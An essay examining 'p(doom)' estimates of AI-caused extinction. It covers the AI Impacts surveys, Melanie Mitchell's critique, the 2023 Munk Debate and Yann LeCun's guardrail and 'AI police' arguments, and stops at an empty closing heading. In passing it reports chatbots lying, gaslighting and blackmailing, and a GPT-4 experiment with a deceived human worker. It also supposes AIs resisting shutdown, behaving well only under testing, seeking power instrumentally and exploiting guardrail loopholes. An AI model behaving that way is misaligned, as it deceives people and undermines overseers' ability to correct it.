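# Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and Andrew Ng on the probability of AI doom

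## What is p(doom), and what would make such a number meaningful?

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, such as people losing control of their future for good. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(A) is the probability of an event A. Many AI researchers and company heads have given figures, which range from almost 0% to almost 100%. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, Melanie Mitchell and Andrew Ng reject the high figures, for different reasons.

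The term probably dates from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk. He used "doom" to mean the end of the world from any cause, and he wondered why people had so consistently overestimated its probability. One of his guesses was attention-seeking. For years, LessWrong's readers and some AI researchers used the phrase half-jokingly. It came into wider use in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (an AI system trained to predict text), and prominent scientists began to warn of AI's dangers.

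Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, told Australia's ABC in July 2023 that his estimate was around 20%. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay that opposes giving such estimates, puts Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, at roughly 95–100%. LeCun is near the bottom of the range, at under 0.01%, which is below the risk from an asteroid, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end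 humanity*.

### Which outcome, by when, and on what condition

These people were not all answering the same question. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several meanings he had seen people give the term, including death by AI within 5–10 years, death by AI within 80–200 years, and death soon after somebody builds superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks). He thought the probabilities of these outcomes could differ wildly.

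A p(doom) figure depends first on which outcome counts as doom. On 3 May 2023 the *Independent* reported that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, saw a 50% chance of doom. On the same day Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, reported a much lower figure from him. The two figures are consistent because the lower one was for an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead, while the 50% covered a much wider class of futures that humanity has irreversibly spoiled. A commenter under King's post imagined a similar misunderstanding. Alice says 90%, meaning that people will probably lose power to AI. Bob thinks that loss is even more likely, at 95%, but he considers it acceptable, so he answers "5%" and Alice wrongly concludes that he is an optimist.

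The deadline matters about as much. If the risk were a constant 1% a year, it would be 9.6% over ten years and 63% over a hundred, and with no deadline it would approach certainty. Yet *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website for Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a 50% estimate that Emad Mostaque, co-founder of Stability AI, gave for "an undefined time period".

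The hidden condition is the easiest of these to miss. Suppose that Anna and Ben agree on everything. Both think there is a 40% chance that somebody builds superintelligence this century. Both think that, if somebody does, the chance of catastrophe is 25%, and that without it AI poses no such danger. The overall probability is then

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom if built) + P(not built) × P(doom if not built) = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.10.

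Anna reports 10%. Ben takes the question to be about what happens once superintelligence exists, and reports 25%. They don't disagree, though a newspaper would report that they do. People can also give the same number while disagreeing about both how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Someone who is sure that superintelligence is coming and thinks it 10% likely to be fatal will say 10%, and so will someone who gives it a 10% chance of ever arriving and is sure that it would be fatal. Some forecasters do state the condition. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, said 50% in October 2026, on the assumption that superintelligence is created.

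Even a well-specified figure can be either a forecaster's own reading of the arguments or that reading adjusted for what other informed people think. Hinton gave both in June 2024. His independent impression was above 50%, and he reached the familiar 10–20% by adjusting for others' views.

### Base rates and credences

A percentage can rest on a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. The Cosmos Institute essay opens with John Graunt, a London merchant who calculated from parish death records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. Anyone could repeat the calculation and check it against the next year's records.

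No such records exist for extinction by AI, so every p(doom) is a credence, which is a probability that expresses a degree of belief. An everyday example is someone who gives a 50% chance that tomorrow's meeting will waste her time. She bases her confidence on the agenda and the guest list, not on records of past meetings. The formal theory requires only that her credences be consistent with one another, so she can't, for example, think extinction by 2040 is more likely than extinction by 2100.

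A track record helps people decide whether to trust somebody else's credence. A practised forecaster's 17% is informative because she has given that figure for hundreds of other questions, and about 17% of those events happened. No such record can build up for extinction. One common scoring rule squares the gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so a lower score is better. If humanity survives, a forecaster who said 10% scores 0.01 and one who said 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Both scores look excellent, and the second looks slightly better. If humanity dies out, the 10% forecaster does better, with 0.81 against 0.9998, but nobody will be alive to compare the scores, so the only scores anyone will ever see are those that favour the lower forecast.

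Survival would be only weak evidence about the risk. Someone might think in 2026 that the risk over the next decade is equally likely to be 10% or zero. After ten years without a catastrophe, she should still give the 10% view a weight of 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%.

Forecasters also can't settle on a p(doom) by borrowing a base rate, because they would first have to decide what kind of event AI doom is. "New technology going wrong", "species-level catastrophe" and "transition in the nature of intelligence" would give different numbers. The Cosmos Institute essay takes this problem from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that it affects degrees of belief too. The essay concludes that a p(doom) can't be wrong about the world and therefore gives us no information about it.

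That goes too far, at least for forecasters who explain how they reached their number. Bengio based his 20% on several inputs, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade and a better than even chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. If human-level AI has not arrived by the end of that decade, he will have to revise his total. A probability for a one-off event can therefore have a definite meaning if the forecaster specifies the outcome, the deadline and the condition, and says which observations short of the catastrophe would raise or lower it. It is still hard to know how much those observations should change the number. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to over 80% in two years, and outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence from those years justified so large an increase.

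### No meaning, no evidence, or tiny

People who wave away p(doom) tend to run together three claims that need separate answers.

One view, held by the Cosmos Institute, is that p(doom) has no meaning. Its essay supports this with the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where one can calculate the odds, and uncertainty, where the situation is too poorly understood to give any. King was impatient with the popular version of this argument. In his experience, people who call p(doom) meaningless accept everyday probabilities without complaint and find a base rate for whatever they already have an intuition about.

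Another objection is that p(doom) has a meaning but no good evidence behind it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, makes this case while granting that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn about them. He writes that credences can be useful for comparing beliefs, but that p(doom) figures come from judgement, without data or a model, and the public takes them for expert estimates. He also objects that the forecasters are young, which is a weaker argument because Hinton was born in 1947. A commenter under King's post called p(doom) at best a Fermi estimate, a rough figure reached by splitting a question into steps, guessing each and multiplying, and assumed that it might be off by a factor of ten either way. Applied to the odds, that error turns 10% into anything from about 1% to a little over 50%, a very wide range that is still well above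 0.01%.

The remaining claim is that p(doom) is tiny. Critics who say this are reporting a p(doom), so they can't also hold that the number is meaningless. If they say that nobody has the evidence to defend 10%, they need to explain what evidence they have for 0.01%.

None of these claims means that AI is safe, and some of the people most afraid of it dislike the metric. Yudkowsky has called trading p(doom)s unhelpful and would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. In 2008 he was already advising against using non-numerical procedures to produce numerical-looking probabilities. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of AI models, has said that he generally hates being asked for his p(doom). King wants to slow AI development down before it kills everyone, and thinks that talk of p(doom) makes this harder because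 people can easily dismiss an unfamiliar claim expressed in unfamiliar mathematical terms.

One practical reason people still estimate p(doom) is that comparing AI safety with other causes by expected lives saved requires a probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute without knowing, by his own account, how worried he should be. But in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he points out that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be over eight million lives.

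### September 2026

Until the autumn of 2026 this was mostly an argument among specialists. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Hubinger put the probability of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%, and that he said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had passed 150 million views two days later.

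Hubinger's figure was more definite than most because he named the outcome (all humans dead) and the deadline, and attached no condition. It was not an outlier among researchers. The typical respondent to the 2022 AI Impacts survey of machine learning researchers had given a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly severe through loss of control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Axios explained that inside a laboratory, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. To outsiders unfamiliar with this usage, it sounded like Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

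Some critics took the affair for marketing, with Anthropic weeks away from selling shares to the public. That fits Coxon badly, because he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Hubinger doesn't have the same defence, because he stayed at the company, although saying there is no plan is an odd way for a safety lead to promote it. LeCun thought the affair was terrible advertising. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

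### The three researchers

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind the current AI boom. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris company that has raised $1.03 billion to build AI that understands the physical world. He therefore has a financial stake in an alternative to the language models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

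Ng founded the Google Brain research team, co-founded the online teaching company Coursera, was chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and is an adjunct professor at Stanford. He has the widest commercial interests of the three. According to the World Economic Forum's *Andrew Ng*, he runs the investment firm AI Fund, chairs LandingAI and Coursera, and is a managing partner of AI Aspire. He also joined Amazon's board in 2024.

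Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute who works on analogy-making and complex systems. Her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) argues that people tend to overestimate what AI can do. She has spent her career at universities and research institutes, not AI companies.

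## Why does Melanie Mitchell distrust the numbers, and what did the Munk Debate show?

In early 2023, people who worried about AI often repeated the claim that half of all AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin used the figure in their talk *The AI Dilemma*. Mitchell looked up its source and wrote a skeptical Substack post about it, titled *Do half of AI researchers believe that there's a 10% chance AI will kill us all?*

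### Eighty-one people

The figure came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey. The organisers contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 738 (17%) responded. Only some of the 738 got a question specifically about extinction, which came in two versions. In one, 149 people gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. In the other, 162 people gave the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause it, and their median answer was 10%.

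The 10% in the popular claim was the median of those 162 answers. Mitchell pointed out that this meant only "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher", according to Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. Techdirt added that some of the 81 were students, and that there are hundreds of thousands of AI researchers in the world.

Mitchell's count is right, but it is less damaging than it sounds. Few people answered each version of the question because AI Impacts chose at random who would see it, not because people refused to answer. A random group of 162 is large enough to estimate, to within about eight percentage points, what share of all 738 respondents would have said 10% or more.

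The response rate is a bigger problem, since nobody knows what the other 83% would have said. The true share of researchers at 10% or above would be about 9% if all of them would have answered below 10%, and about 91% if all of them would have answered 10% or above. Both extremes are very unlikely, but Mitchell was right to object to "half of AI researchers", because the claim covered people who had never replied.

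### What the 2023 survey fixed

AI Impacts ran a larger version of the survey in 2023. It wrote to around 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 (15%) responded. When asked about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example, 38% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. On the three questions directly about extinction, 41% to 51% did, as IFLScience reported.

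| What respondents gave a probability for | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, e.g. extinction | 5% | 5% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 5% |
| Inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | not asked | 5% |

The 2022 survey was missing from peer-reviewed journals, which Techdirt called no coincidence, but the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* had already published the near-identical 2016 survey and has since published the 2023 one.

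Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answered other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. In the 2023 survey, 95% of the people who answered at least one question finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so respondents were not quitting when they reached the word "extinction".

She also looked for signs that worried people had been more eager to take part. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. More convincingly, the median was still 5% among people who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. People who had given the subject so little thought are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote their fears about it.

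It is harder to rule out that sceptics chose not to take part. A tiny informal poll suggested that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents had declined because of their opinions. Grace writes in the AI Impacts FAQ that this seems unlikely and would have only a small effect on the results anyway. But the effect would not be small in the worst case, where all of that tenth would have answered 0%. They would make up 8.5% of everyone contacted, compared with the 15% who took part. Adding them would lower the median to roughly the current 22nd percentile, which could be well below 5%.

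Margaret Mitchell (a different person from Melanie Mitchell), chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, gave another reason for caution in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* in January 2024. She had ignored her invitation to take the survey, and she speculated that junior people were more likely to reply because they tend to have fewer emails to deal with.

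A researcher can expect AI to do more good than harm and still give catastrophe a 5% chance. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. A separate survey from University College London therefore doesn't contradict these findings. Of its 4,260 AI researchers, 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025).

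### Are researchers' guesses evidence?

None of this addresses the objection that the answers are guesses. Even a perfect survey of every AI researcher would show what they believe, but not whether they are good at predicting extinction.

AI Impacts' own results give some reason to doubt the numbers. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way, yet it got the higher median. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggested that this might just be because different people answered the two questions and the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. The same thing happened in 2023 with several times as many answers, which makes chance a less plausible explanation. People may find a catastrophe more believable when they are given a cause.

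The respondents' forecasts about work are even less consistent. In 2023 they estimated a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automatable by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the two dates would be 69 years apart.

In 2023, the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and colleagues found a more extreme case. They told one group how rare some unlikely events are (the odds of dying by lightning, for instance, are about one in 300,000), then asked for answers as "one in" some number instead of a percentage. The answers for extinction were nearly six orders of magnitude lower, a drop that would turn 5% into something like one in 20 million. AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, as far as Grace knows, and that the lower numbers may be no more accurate. Grace also points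 out that someone who meant 0.0001% and felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably enter 0 or 1, not 5. These replies are fair, but they don't settle how much of anyone's p(doom) comes from the format of the question.

Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable. She defends the surveys by saying that people used to claim nobody working in AI worried about extinction, and the surveys proved them wrong. She adds that governments have to act on somebody's guess anyway, since regulating AI and leaving it alone are both bets on how it will turn out. By her argument, the surveys are a good reason to investigate the danger, even if 5% is a poor measurement of it.

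A 2025 survey by Severin Field may help explain why experts' guesses differ so much. He asked 111 AI experts how familiar they were with AI safety concepts, what objections they had to the field and how they reacted to its arguments. They fell into two clusters, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts.

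A single survey can't show whether sceptics doubt the risk because they haven't read the arguments, as a believer in high p(doom)s could conclude, or whether people who already worry about the risk are more likely to learn the vocabulary. If Field's sample is at all typical, many of the researchers who gave AI Impacts a probability of extinction had never heard of one of the main arguments for it, which is a problem for anyone who cites their answers as expert opinion.

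### The debate in Toronto

Mitchell argued her case at a Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023. The resolution was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Mitchell spoke against it. Mitchell had already debated a similar motion with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

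In an interview with The Hub before the debate, Mitchell said that current AI systems "have no agency of their own" and don't want anything. She thought the press made them look more independent than they were. The *New York Times* had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots off websites) and lied to him. When she looked into the story, she found that a person had prompted the model throughout, suggested hiring someone and done all the typing. GPT-4 couldn't access the web. Her correction is a good one about that experiment, but it is less reassuring about AI in general, because today's agents do browse the web and run programs without a person typing in every step.

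Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording, outlines Mitchell's opening statement. She rejected the scenario in which people ask a superintelligence to fix climate change and it does so by getting rid of the people. She argued that a machine smarter than humans in every respect would have the common sense to know they hadn't meant that. She also rejected the scenario in which terrorists use AI to destroy humanity, arguing that they can already find instructions for making weapons online and would still have to get past many layers of institutions and technology. She told The Hub that bad actors were the only plausible route to an existential catastrophe, but that she didn't believe in that one either.

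The best answer to her point about common sense is that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, gives the example of high-functioning sociopaths, who know that murder is wrong but don't care. Bengio argued that a machine might act against people's wishes because an agent has to survive to achieve almost any goal, and may need to control its surroundings to survive. That makes the scenario possible, but its probability depends on how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, which LeCun discussed more than Mitchell did.

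Mitchell also recalled that people made similar predictions about superintelligent machines in the 1950s and 60s and were wrong. Tegmark could reply that experts had recently been wrong in the other direction. He told The Hub that three years earlier, most AI researchers had thought mastering language was decades away. Researchers have misjudged AI timelines both ways, so their record doesn't favour a late date over an early one.

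Mitchell's central charge was that the threat is speculation without scientific evidence. Bengio replied by referring to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's teapot, an example of something people shouldn't believe in just because nobody can disprove it. He said there is no evidence of a teapot flying between Jupiter and Saturn, but there is clear evidence that AI systems have been getting more intelligent. That evidence supports one part of the argument that AI is dangerous. Tim Scarfe and David Foster, in a podcast listed on Chartable, thought the other parts were missing. They faulted Tegmark for saying that AI's "blast radius" could include all of humanity without giving a credible mechanism.

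Finally, Mitchell argued that talk of extinction diverts attention from disinformation, bias and other harms that AI already causes. Byrnes strongly disliked this argument and wrote that, by the same logic, climate change distracts from obesity, and so on. A commenter objected that public attention is limited, so it matters where it goes. That seems right, but how much attention extinction deserves depends on how likely it is, so Mitchell would first have to show that the risk is negligible. Byrnes believed it was above 10% within 50 years, and a risk that high would not be a distraction.

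### Sixty-seven per cent to sixty-four

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the resolution and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed after the debate, so the organisers held the second vote by email. The initial count was 61% in favour and 39% against, and the final count was 64% to 36%, according to von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* (2023). Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists the result as a three-point swing and a win for Mitchell and LeCun.

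Munk Debates (2023) also described this as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions, which can't be inferred from the totals. If 13% had switched from yes to no and 10% from no to yes, the totals would have been the same.

The three-point swing could easily be noise. Even if the people who voted by email were a random sample of the audience, there would have to be about a thousand of them for a swing that size to exceed ordinary sampling error. They probably weren't a random sample, since people who answer an email about a debate tend to have liked or disliked something about it. There is also some evidence of a bigger swing. Von Wendt, who thought Bengio and Tegmark had much stronger arguments, counted raised hands among people seated behind the stage and got almost a tie.

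The audience had also chosen to attend a debate on AI and human extinction, so it wasn't a representative sample of the public. Nobody asked its members for a probability, and someone who thought the risk was 2% could reasonably have voted either way. The result is at most weak evidence that LeCun and Mitchell were a little more persuasive that night, and it is not evidence about how dangerous AI is.

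The write-up contained an example of the kind of number Mitchell distrusts. Von Wendt at first listed Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10–50%. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI, not catastrophe, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### "No time soon" and "no threat"

Byrnes thought the two sides talked past each other for much of the evening. They were unclear about whether an estimate of the risk should count the efforts people will make to prevent a catastrophe. An outsider who counts on the fire brigade can say that fires rarely spread through cities, while the head of the brigade has to plan for it constantly. The debaters also kept treating the size of the risk and the need for restrictions as one question. Byrnes himself considers AI a very big existential risk but was weakly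 against a proposed ban on large training runs.

The confusion that matters most for Mitchell's position was about time. Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive within 5 to 20 years. LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive in that time too, though not through LLMs. Mitchell thought AI capable of posing an existential risk would not arrive in the foreseeable future, but didn't say how long that was. The resolution, however, set no deadline. Byrnes remarks that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would deny it was an existential threat. Bengio had told The Hub that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years off, because preparing for it would take time.

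Mitchell was confident only about the near future. Asked what AI will be like 500 years from now, she told The Hub, "There's no way I could possibly answer." So her case against the resolution rests on the claim "no time soon". Byrnes replies that 30 years is still foreseeable (people plan pensions and power stations over longer periods) and that nobody should be 99% sure what AI researchers will fail to do in that time.

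Suppose someone is 95% sure that superintelligence won't arrive within 30 years, and thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if it does. Her p(doom) for those 30 years is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. To lower it to 0.01% without changing the 10%, she would have to be 99.9% sure that superintelligence won't arrive in that time.

### Unsupported, but not meaningless

Mitchell has made claims about the likely effects of AI that evidence could support or undermine, so her statements do not support the view that she thinks p(doom) is meaningless. When the interviewer from The Hub suggested that people might gradually hand over all their decisions to machines, she replied, "I just don't see any evidence for that." She also expected society's resilience to keep AI from becoming an existential threat. Von Wendt recalls that she declined to give a number at the Munk Debate. Her side conceded that the risk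 was not zero but called it negligible.

So Mitchell holds both that the high estimates lack evidence and that the risk in the near future is very low, but the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Byrnes asks us to imagine astronomers watching a fleet of alien spaceships come closer every year. Nobody would have a validated model of what the aliens would do, but it would still be absurd to call the danger negligible.

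The comparison is a little unfair to Mitchell, because everyone in it can see the fleet, while she doubts that there is one. But it does show why it is a mistake to demand a validated model before taking a risk seriously and then treat the absence of a model as good news. Mitchell therefore has to rely on her positive reasons for thinking the risk is low, which are that AI systems have no goals of their own, that superintelligence is far off and that society is resilient. She gave the first as a description of AI systems in 2023, and it would have to stay true for decades to support her view.

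Mitchell was still asking for evidence in September 2025, when she published *Magical Thinking on AI*, a response to *New York Times* columns in which Thomas Friedman had warned of an approaching superintelligence. The Decoder's *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* reports that she argued his claims lacked scientific evidence and that training data could explain his examples, which included AI "teaching itself" new languages and chatbots pursuing hidden agendas.

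Mitchell accepted that chatbots behave badly. She had written a column for *Science* in July 2025 about why they were "misbehaving in all kinds of ways", and introduced it in her newsletter, *AI: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, under a headline about lying, gaslighting and blackmail. Her dispute with Friedman was about what such behaviour proves. If a chatbot learned blackmail from its training data, the blackmail is poor evidence that it has secret plans, though an agent with access to someone's email could do the same damage with or without such plans.

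## Why does Yann LeCun rank AI below an asteroid as a threat?

At the Munk Debate, LeCun thought human-level AI might arrive within 20 years, so he can't base a low p(doom) on superintelligence being far off, as Mitchell does. His confidence has to come from his reasons for thinking people will keep such machines under control.

### Where the number comes from

The usual source for LeCun's figure is an April 2024 TechRadar article, which put his estimate at "<0.01%, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". The article doesn't quote him or say when he gave the figure, and it refers readers to an unnamed list for other people's estimates. That list may have been the *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI's list has "less likely than an asteroid" beside LeCun's name.

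The asteroid comparison predates the 0.01% figure. Von Wendt's table of the debaters' positions, in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, gives LeCun's probability as "As small as that of being wiped out by an asteroid". But von Wendt was summarising the debate as he understood it, and his wording makes the two risks equal rather than ranking AI lower. LeCun probably did make some such comparison, but somebody else could easily have turned it into a percentage, so it is safest to treat 0.01% as a figure that others attribute to him.

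In September 2026, LeCun compared AI doom with nuclear war instead of an asteroid. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that he considers any guess a wild one, but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That is a much weaker claim, because someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance this century could say the same with a p(doom) of 1%, a hundred times the figure attributed to LeCun.

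### How likely is an asteroid?

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about 1 in a million over the next century. LeCun's supposed estimate for AI is both "under 0.01%", or 1 in 10,000, and below the risk from an asteroid, so its two limits differ about a hundredfold. They don't contradict each other, since "under 0.01%" includes 1 in a million, but anyone who remembers only the percentage will remember a risk far larger than the asteroid's. The missing deadline makes this worse, because at Ord's rate the risk from asteroids would take 10,000 years to add up to 0.01%.

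Geologists can estimate a base rate for asteroid impacts by dating the craters. If an impact like the one that killed off the dinosaurs 66 million years ago happens about once in that time, the chance in any one century is about 1 in 660,000, close to Ord's figure. Astronomers can then refine this estimate by finding large asteroids and calculating their orbits.

Nobody can do either for AI, so LeCun's estimate is a degree of belief, and comparing it with an asteroid makes it sound better measured than it is. PauseAI's list has the same fault in the other direction, because it ranks experts' guesses alongside Russian roulette and shark attacks. Taken literally, LeCun's comparison requires him to be about 99.9999% sure that AI won't cause a catastrophe this century, which is hard to reconcile with his view that any guess is a wild one. It makes more sense as a figure of speech for a risk too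 small to worry about, and whether to believe the risk is that small depends on his arguments.

### Orangutans and taxis

LeCun argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a 2023 interview, he said that the smartest people mostly don't want to lead. He thinks evolution gave the desire to dominate to social species, such as chimpanzees, wolves and humans. He says orangutans are almost as smart as we are, but they aren't social and don't want to dominate anybody. In his view, an AI would have that desire only if its designers built it in.

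A commenter on *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* looked this up and found that orangutans do seek power when their offspring's survival depends on it. A bigger problem with the example is that orangutans are critically endangered, largely because people clear their forests for timber and palm oil. Most of these people are indifferent to orangutans. LeCun rejects the argument that AI might destroy us through indifference, on the grounds that AIs won't be a species competing with ours. But a palm oil company isn't a species either, and it can still destroy the forests orangutans live in.

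LeCun's own account of planning shows how an AI could seek power without having a drive to do so. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that to get from his office in New York to Paris, he has to split the goal into subgoals. He has to get to the airport and catch a plane. To get to the airport he needs a taxi, so he has to go down to the street, and before that he has to stand up from his chair. He seeks a taxi only because it helps him reach Paris, and an AI could likewise seek money or computing power as a step towards some other goal.

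This is the instrumental convergence argument again, and it doesn't make a takeover likely. An AI asked to book one flight would gain little by controlling the airport, and its designers could penalise it for trying. Its safety would then depend on how well they designed the penalties.

### Guardrails

LeCun's plan for this is a type of AI that he calls objective-driven. He described it to Fridman in March 2024, and Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records him agreeing with critics that LLMs "are not controllable". An objective-driven AI would have a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. It would search through possible plans for the one with the lowest cost, where

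cost = distance from the goal + penalties for breaking guardrails,

and it would calculate both parts from the outcome it predicts. If the penalties are high enough, the AI will never choose a plan that it expects to break a guardrail. LeCun's examples of guardrails were to obey humans, and not to obey them if that would hurt other humans. Fridman said he had heard that one before, and LeCun replied that it might have been in a book. He presumably meant Isaac Asimov's robot stories, in which rules like these keep going wrong.

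In TIME, LeCun said that such a system "by construction" could not produce an output that violates its guardrails, and that designing them is somewhat like designing laws. But this guarantee covers only what the AI predicts. He told Fridman that a planner can be wrong if its objective doesn't match the real one or if its world model is inaccurate. With an inaccurate model, the AI could approve a plan that hurts people. A badly written guardrail may be even more dangerous, since an AI that searches for the plan that scores best on its objective will tend to find whatever the guardrail fails to cover. Laws have loopholes too, but the police are usually stronger than the people who find them. In *Munk AI debate*, Byrnes thought that LeCun's design would lead to AIs that pursue their own interests.

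By 2024 LeCun was claiming less. He told Fridman that there would be no mathematical proof of safety, that some guardrails would turn out to be wrong, and that engineers would correct them as they went. He called it "ridiculous" to think that we will die if we get it slightly wrong.

### Learning from crashes

LeCun's favourite analogy is the turbojet. Engineers made jet engines safe by refining the design for decades, not by discovering a general principle of safety, until a two-engine airliner could take people halfway around the world. He told TIME that fearing superintelligence is like imagining that somebody in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand passengers without testing it. He expects AI to reach the level of a cat or a parrot before it becomes superintelligent, and to become safer as it improves.

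TIME added an editor's note saying that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind today's aviation safety. Investigators could learn from those crashes because everyone else was still alive, and because a broken engine can't deliberately conceal its fault. An AI's errors would be much harder to correct if it resisted being switched off or behaved well only during tests. Gradual progress helps if weaker AIs show the same faults first, but much less if the worst faults appear only in AIs strong enough to prevent anyone from fixing them. LeCun and his critics disagree mainly about how much warning people will get.

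The analogy also depends on regulation. LeCun told Fridman that engine makers have no separate group for turbojet safety, because a better engine is a safer one. But they can't sell an engine for passenger aircraft until an aviation authority has certified it. According to the Korean outlet iNews24, LeCun included this condition in Seoul on 12 October 2026, when he said that developing AI is safer than building jets if people set suitable safety standards.

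Competition could interfere with careful testing. Axios points out that investors are pressing AI companies to build quickly, and that the companies have rivals in the United States and China. In a 2023 Twitter exchange, LeCun wrote that at worst people won't find a good way to make these systems safe and so won't deploy them, which assumes that every developer would hold back a system it couldn't make safe.

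If an AI goes rogue, LeCun expects other AIs to stop it. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he calls this "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". He thinks no developer will get far enough ahead to escape these AI police, because new techniques spread quickly. Other people reproduced AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, within three months. But if techniques spread that fast, careless developers will get them too. If 20 developers each had a 99% chance of keeping their AI under control, there would still be an 18% chance of at least one failure. Other AIs would have to stop the rogue one even where attack is easier than defence. Releasing a pathogen, for instance, takes much less time than distributing a vaccine.

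### Can these reasons add up to 0.01%?

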